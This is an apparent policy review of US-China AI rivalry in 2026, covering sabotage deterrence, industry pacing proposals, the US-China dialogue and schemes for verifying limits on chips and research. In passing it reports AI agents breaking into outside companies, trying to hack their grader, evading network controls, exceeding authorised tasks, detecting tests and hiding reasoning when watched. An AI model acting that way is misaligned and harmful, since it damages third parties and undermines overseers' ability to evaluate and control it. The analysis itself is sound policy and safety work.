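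| 5 | Fires conventional missiles at data centres | As a nuclear attack |

The last mistake is particularly dangerous. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American leaders would have to decide what to do before the missiles landed.

Going through these steps takes five of the six months. If China actually has only three months, it will be too late unless it skips the milder steps. If it has two years, it will have fired missiles at a nuclear power long before it needed to. Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could finish too quickly for rivals to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a country that needs several months to gather evidence and give warnings will feel pressure to start early.

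A small change in the evidence could also decide whether China attacks. Suppose Beijing expects a missile strike to halve the chance of American domination but to carry a 10% risk of nuclear war, which it considers twice as bad as domination. It should then strike only if it thinks the chance of domination without a strike is above 40%. One persuasive spy report could raise its estimate from 30% to 50%, and Beijing would have no reliable way to check the report.

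The American response could make things worse. After the second or third attack, the company might spread its work across more sites, cut off outsiders and hurry to finish. These are sensible precautions against sabotage, but the Chinese government would see them as a final push for dominance.

The dispute could still end peacefully at any step before missile strikes. The company could suspend its automated research while the governments talked, and Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably limit its own AI in return. It would have to, because sabotaging American projects while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke the United States to escalate.

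### How likely this is, and what else might work

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are guesses, but they show where people disagree. One commenter on his review is much more confident that China would use at least the milder kinds of sabotage, and expects a few years of low-level cyberattacks while both countries keep making progress. That outcome is close to what happened in the tabletop exercises, and it seems more likely than a stable peace or missile strikes.

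Some researchers at RAND would rather not rely on threats of attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead.

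Resilience would help a country survive falling behind in AI, which could make it less desperate to stop a rival. But protecting AI projects from attack would remove the vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal relies on. A government would do better to start with protections that don't make its own bid for dominance easier, such as sturdier power grids and more secure nuclear command systems. If the US and China both did this, each would have less reason to attack the other's data centres.

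## The 2026 calls to slow down and the objection that China would win

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to slow AI developers down by threatening them. In 2026 several developers said they wanted to slow down anyway, and some briefly did. Their decisions are better evidence about competition and safety than the payoffs in a model, but there are few such decisions, and most have more than one possible explanation.

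### From a dropped pledge to a pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause under the new policy unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In 2025 OpenAI had already warned that it could loosen its safeguards if a rival put out a high-risk model that lacked similar ones, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

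In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed people who had been unmoved by years of talk about extinction.

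At the end of July, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually gained more than 1,300 signatures. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI, which is less than asking for an immediate slowdown.

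Over the next two months, companies held back some of their own work. The table is based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by the Associated Press and Reuters.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run and some other training | Two weeks or more | The hacking ability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the need for better security |
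| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability and its riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | The break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent got around network controls |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

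### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had, he said, been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his fear that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

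He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
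2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so they would need the government's help.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** This could start with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and go as far as a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a "narrow" power to redact what they write. Amodei gives METR as an example of an evaluation organisation, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, complains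 that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Congress could deal with both complaints by having a government body choose and pay the evaluators.

People have proposed pausing AI since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

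*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay by that night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit embedded evaluators too. But none of the three specified a pace. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use the model to build the next one.

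### Slowing down without losing the lead

As recently as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder compared the essay to a Cold War playbook. In its paper on competition with China, Anthropic described the task as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage".

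He still holds most of these views. In the September essay, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could overtake them. He thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous because Chinese developers would take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and because, if those risks did not end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

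Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities. Bauschard's better complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain how large a Chinese lead would have to be, or in which abilities, before China could dominate anyone.

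Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Chinese models are only about six to seven months behind, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead, they would have to lengthen it before they could gain even a year. Amodei's plan includes ways to do this: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation.

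Sinha sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible on timing, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But they create a political problem, because Beijing is less likely to join the third step if the rest of the plan is designed to hold it back. Chinese state media have already attacked the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

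### What would happen to Chinese AI

The usual objection depends on China continuing at its old pace if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts that it would, because Chinese companies are fast partly because of American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese companies distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data similar to the Americans' for less money. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven.

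The effect of a slowdown would depend on how American companies did it. One way is to finish models at the usual speed but release them later. Suppose that Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones, and that American companies hold each model back for six more months. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. But ChinaTalk points out that this isn't really pacing, since American capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. Delaying releases would give testers more time with each model but do little about AI that builds its own successors.

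The other way is to restrict what companies use to develop AI, such as their compute or their use of AI to do AI research. This would shrink the lead, but perhaps by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms become four times as efficient, effective compute grows 20-fold a year. Cutting American compute in half would then set the companies back by a little under three months. The delay would be longer if fewer chips also meant fewer experiments and slower progress in algorithms. ChinaTalk expects restrictions like these to use up a good part of the lead but not all of it, and concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing a deal with China.

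This result is encouraging for supporters of pacing, but it depends on an estimate of how much China gains by following, which nobody knows well. If following gains China only two months, American restraint would slow China far less. The United States also could not block everything that Chinese companies learn from it. A 13-month lead is therefore an upper limit, and Amodei's extra year would use up nearly all of it.

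### Those who reject slowing down

President Trump rejected the plan within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also repeated that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Sinha notes that in Roussel and colleagues' model, such beliefs about the winner's gains leave the least room for an agreement.

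The Dossier objected to the July letter for a similar reason. It argued that a pacing agreement would bind only the United States, because nobody could inspect AI laboratories across a country as large and closed as China. It compared such an agreement to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised immediate cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030.

This objection is strong against signing a vague treaty and trusting Beijing to keep it, but weak against developing tools for pacing, which would presumably include ways to check compliance. It also has little bearing on Amodei's first two steps, which depend on the size of the American lead rather than on any Chinese promise. If ChinaTalk is right, that lead would survive a modest slowdown.

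Some people in the industry also opposed slowing down. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said so two days before the essay appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that companies could look after their own models without an industry-wide slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

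Sacks made the related argument that the two leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down and already have a reason to be careful, because they are liable for the harm their products do. Two chief executives added that customers would abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha replies that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, not its customers, so customers had little reason to punish the company. Liability does cover outsiders, but courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst disasters.

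Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with several colleagues. They aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. They also want a longer lead over China, to allow more time for managing the risks. Amodei wants much the same things but thinks it is already time to slow down.

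### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, so he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself.

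Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. That would answer Trump's question about why an industry would ask for rules. If companies needed a certificate for any model above a certain capability, for example, the leading ones would probably keep their lead. Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI called Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. He also sees a weakness in this suspicion, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

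Certificates would favour the leading companies because they cost a small company relatively more than a large one, whereas a speed limit on the most advanced models would affect the leaders first and let everyone else catch up. Amodei's proposals contain some of each, so who gained would depend on the details of any law. Companies in third countries have more reason to worry because, as Sinha points out, every measure in the plan for slowing China would also slow other countries that are behind, such as India.

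### The accord and the autumn

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it as similar to his first step. Published reports of its terms mention no limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

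By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the most advanced models. He again called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admitted that although leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, it makes the whole field go faster.

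The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. He thinks that other companies copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are nowhere near good enough to make up for the added speed. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, but thinks it works less well.

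On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Wang, who had helped write the proposal for deterring a race by sabotage, now said that AI researchers would have to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that month that AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements", and he opposed any rules that would "stifle" it.

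### Whether competition made companies less careful

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules both mention competitors. This is good evidence that competition affects what the companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence that it affects what they do, since a company can write an exception into its rules and never use it. Anthropic's old pledge may also have been impractical for other reasons.

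Testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. They also tried to judge it by reading its written reasoning, but it wrote much less when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

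Rodriguez blames competition, arguing that every week a company waits, rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. This is plausible, but OpenAI may have judged the risk acceptable because it limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Longer testing might not have helped much, because the methods were failing. So the case is better evidence that a company will release a model after inconclusive tests than that competition shortens testing.

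Many experts think racing is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and may then revise their own. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), they rated the harm they expected from each risk over five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so Amodei's botnet could qualify.

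Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest of any risk. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12% to 21.6%). With practical precautions, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%, which suggests they thought better policies could substantially reduce the danger from competition.

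These figures summarise what experts believed before most of the events of 2026. They do not show that competition changes what companies do. The definition given to the experts already included the claim that a race makes companies more likely to release unsafe systems. It also covered companies and "state-like actors" together, so an expert worried only about OpenAI and Anthropic could have given the same answer as one worried only about Washington and Beijing.

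The pauses, however, show that competition didn't make restraint impossible. OpenAI held back its largest training run while Anthropic was beating it commercially, and Meta delayed a model even though Meta was behind both companies. But the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, and companies made them after a break-in or an alarming test, when going ahead might have brought lawsuits or new laws. No leading company is yet known to have given up several months, or its place at the front, for safety.

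A lead may have made these pauses easier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. Anthropic's February policy also makes pausing conditional on having a lead. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a leader has room to be careful. However, the effect of the lead is hard to separate from that of the incidents, since the companies had much the same lead before July and did not pause.

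### American rivals and Chinese ones

A two-week pause uses up about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month lead. No Chinese company could have overtaken OpenAI in that time, but Anthropic could have released a better model. So when an American company says it cannot wait a few weeks, it is almost certainly thinking of an American competitor. Chinese companies compete for customers by selling cheaper models, but that puts more pressure on American companies to cut prices than to release their next frontier model sooner.

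Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom, and Karpf describes a contest for market share and investors' money. In Gan's model, too, American laboratories would still feel pressure to hurry even if China dropped out. If commercial competition is driving the race in this way, the second of Amodei's three steps could remove much of the haste before any agreement with Beijing.

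Rivalry with China matters more in Washington. Trump's answer to proposals for slowing down is that the United States must win, and Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian AI as a reason not to pause altogether. The rivalry therefore seems to better explain why the government doesn't restrain the companies than why the companies hurry. An antitrust waiver and evaluators who could report cheating would help test this. If American companies could check on one another and still refused to slow down by a month or two, they could no longer blame their American rivals, and could hardly blame China, which is six months behind.

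## The United States-China dialogue on superintelligence and the problem of verification

The third step in Amodei's plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments, mainly China. By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about incidents, but had not agreed to limit what anyone builds. A limit would be much harder to negotiate, because neither government would keep to one for long without a way to check that the other was complying.

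### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI. Diplomats met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. That November the two presidents affirmed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this affirmation with official talks about other military uses of AI.

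Trump and Xi did not agree to hold a formal dialogue until May 2026, in Beijing, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Unofficial talks began earlier. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, counts 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution since 2019. The two institutions also published reports on what each side means by its AI terms.

The governments announced the details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists AI seventh. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's version. The table compares the two sides' accounts of the September visit and the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November.

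| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, discussed in Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

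The names differ mostly because Trump prefers "super intelligence". He claimed that Xi liked the term too. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

More importantly, neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody knows how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington might have called it a domestic matter, while Beijing might have thought the channel was meant for exactly this kind of case, in which AI agents attack a company without orders.

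Treasury Secretary Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests could be the most useful part of the dialogue, since governments that measure AI differently will struggle to agree on a limit on it.

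The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. The second rule is much weaker than the first, because it would forbid almost nothing that either army does now. The first would forbid a ship's missile defences from firing automatically, which navies have allowed for decades.

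VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke about human control of AI in general. The understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is weaker because either government could later deny having agreed to it. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier.

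Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far they have not announced any caps on computing power or capabilities, inspections or penalties.

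Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. As the name suggests, each country would work on the safety of its own AI. This needs little trust and may be as much as the two governments can manage for now, but it would not stop either country from racing.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

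Most plans for checking limits on AI begin with chips, because few companies can make them and large data centres are easy to see. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can photograph its rival's data centres from space without permission, but it needs permission to send inspectors. Using chips that transmit their location requires a further agreement about hardware.

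In the simplest scheme, each country declares how many advanced chips it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that governments could start this immediately with existing technology.

Inspectors can count declared chips to check whether any are missing. To find chips that a country never declared, they would have to compare its declarations with factory and customs records. If those records showed two million chips but could be wrong by 1%, the country could hide 20,000 chips, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Smuggling makes the records even less reliable.

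Inspectors inside a data centre can also check its power supply and cabling, but they can't tell what the chips are computing without examining the work itself, which is what companies and armies most want to keep secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, discusses this conflict between transparency and security, as well as the difficulty of proving compliance when no number of clean inspections can rule out an illegal training run. The report still concludes that verification may be workable.

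### Watching the training and the research

A stricter agreement would allow training only on clusters that inspectors audit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how this might work. Software could monitor a cluster's power draw and memory use to distinguish training from serving customers. Automated reviewers could then read the training code and report only whether it breaks the rules, so inspectors would not learn the company's secrets.

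Auditing big clusters could also expose algorithms discovered secretly on a few hidden chips. A developer who found a better algorithm this way would want to use it on a big cluster, where reviewers would notice an undeclared method. But the developer might disguise the work, and auditors can only inspect the clusters they know about.

Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore asks how governments could check a ban on some kinds of AI research. He lists 28 methods, some of which already have close precedents elsewhere:

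| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects that employ people | Projects run mostly by AI | An American financial regulator has paid over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Auditors who work inside companies | Banned work at declared companies | Work done elsewhere | Resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant |
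| Searches at short notice | Files and chips at a suspicious site | Sites that nobody suspects | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them, but no country has ever asked for one |
| Statements signed by several employees | Violations that some staff won't cover up | A disciplined secret project | American executives must certify their companies' accounts |

Small experiments would be nearly impossible to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need skilled researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people in the world could advance the frontier, and Scher guesses that a credible ban would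 cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

This becomes much harder once AI can do the research. A secret project would then need only computing power, not human researchers who might seek asylum or talk to journalists. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem of all and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying would be the best ways to find them.

He also warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression. A police force that already flags people for using too much electricity could easily find other uses for software that watches scientists at work. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would also take a far greater risk than an American one, even if another country promised asylum to the engineer's family.

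### Why an agreement has a clock

Even good inspectors are useful only if they find a violation while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time there might be in a model of two countries that both pause capability research for 36 months.

When the pause begins, the follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. The gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up.

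The other country's only way to deter cheating is to restart its own research when it discovers a violation. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1 if it does. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2*q*,

which is no better than 2.5 once *q* reaches about 32%. When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors can achieve this even if they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project. When it needs only six months, they have to work twice as fast, and in the model that costs twice as much.

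Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than accept the inspections, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

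If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last longer, until month 31.8, when the pause is nearly over. It would also last longer, until month 25.5, if the two countries promised to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify this. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If each country needed two months to restart its research after discovering a violation, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

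### Why near-equals find it harder

A follower with as many chips as the leader relies less on copying, so it doesn't slow down as it catches up. Gan calculates that such a follower, starting six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement could start. If the two countries were level, any secret progress would immediately put the country that cheated ahead, and the prospects for an agreement would depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. There can be no agreement if six months of progress is enough, but one could last until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months.

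Supporters of export controls rarely argue that the controls could let Washington sign an agreement with less fear. If China were short of chips, it would take longer to catch up after cheating. But Beijing would have to sign as well, and it might see an agreement that depends on its weakness as a trap.

The dates are not forecasts. Gan says that some of the values in the game are not based on evidence, and its estimate of the burden of monitoring leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. In the model, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack. A 32% chance of discovery in time might deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but it would not reassure the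 other side, because a cheat would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

A shared fear of losing control helps two countries agree to stop, but it can also make the agreement harder to enforce. If racing carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as it does in the scenario from which Gan takes many of the model's numbers, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of retaliation. The threat to race would become believable only after about six months of safety research had lowered the risk enough, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4.

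The catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, and Gan treats that growth as fixed. The most direct way to slow the shrinking would be to stop adding chips. An agreement that also capped the number of chips would last longer, though it would cost the chip industry and AI companies a great deal.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is a full proposal for a verified agreement, in the form of a story. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040:

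- **2029:** The two countries agree not to race. Each declares its chips, and inspectors count them.
- **Early 2030s:** AI keeps improving quickly, but developers train it only in audited data centres and open their research to scrutiny.
- **2035:** Both countries pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and use it for alignment research.
- **2040:** They restart.

Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, each government would control its own companies and the other would check the results, with no world regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that about 99% of the computing power used for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about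 1% to the cost of a new data centre. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the technology would take one to two years to develop.

The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or both would build new data centres where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for instance, and China in Canada. Either arrangement would preserve the mutual vulnerability that deterrence by sabotage depends on, but the two sides would negotiate it in advance. It would also address Gan's clock, because neither country could use chips added during the agreement to win a race afterwards.

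Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is convincing while the open projects are advancing, but they are paused from 2035 to 2040. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a secret project with 1.5% as many chips as a leading open one would work at about 12% of the open project's full speed. Five years of secret work would then be worth about seven months of open progress. That estimate leaves out any help from the secret project's own improving AI. Whether seven months is dangerous depends on how sudden an intelligence explosion would be.

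The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

### Distrust and better algorithms

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan solves the wrong problem. Inspectors can discover whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep obeying when its leaders or its relative power change. He also rejects the claim that the system would work without trust, because each side would have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes, and believe that the other's inspectors were not there to spy.

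He is right that some trust is unavoidable, but even a temporary agreement can be useful. If it gave alignment researchers two extra years and then collapsed, the world might still be safer, as long as neither side had used the time to prepare to race ahead.

Critics also worry that researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on ordinary computers, which would make counting advanced chips pointless. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that many small chips are a poor substitute for a $40,000 AI chip because they have too little memory and take too long to exchange data. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that need very little computing power have been rare.

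Gradual progress in training efficiency may be a bigger threat than a sudden breakthrough. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell fourfold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 100 after five years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, when researchers could run fewer large experiments. But Plan A's openness about research, which helps inspectors, would also help anyone who wanted to use the results in secret. The plan assumes it will take about ten years for computing power that nobody can track to become a practical alternative.

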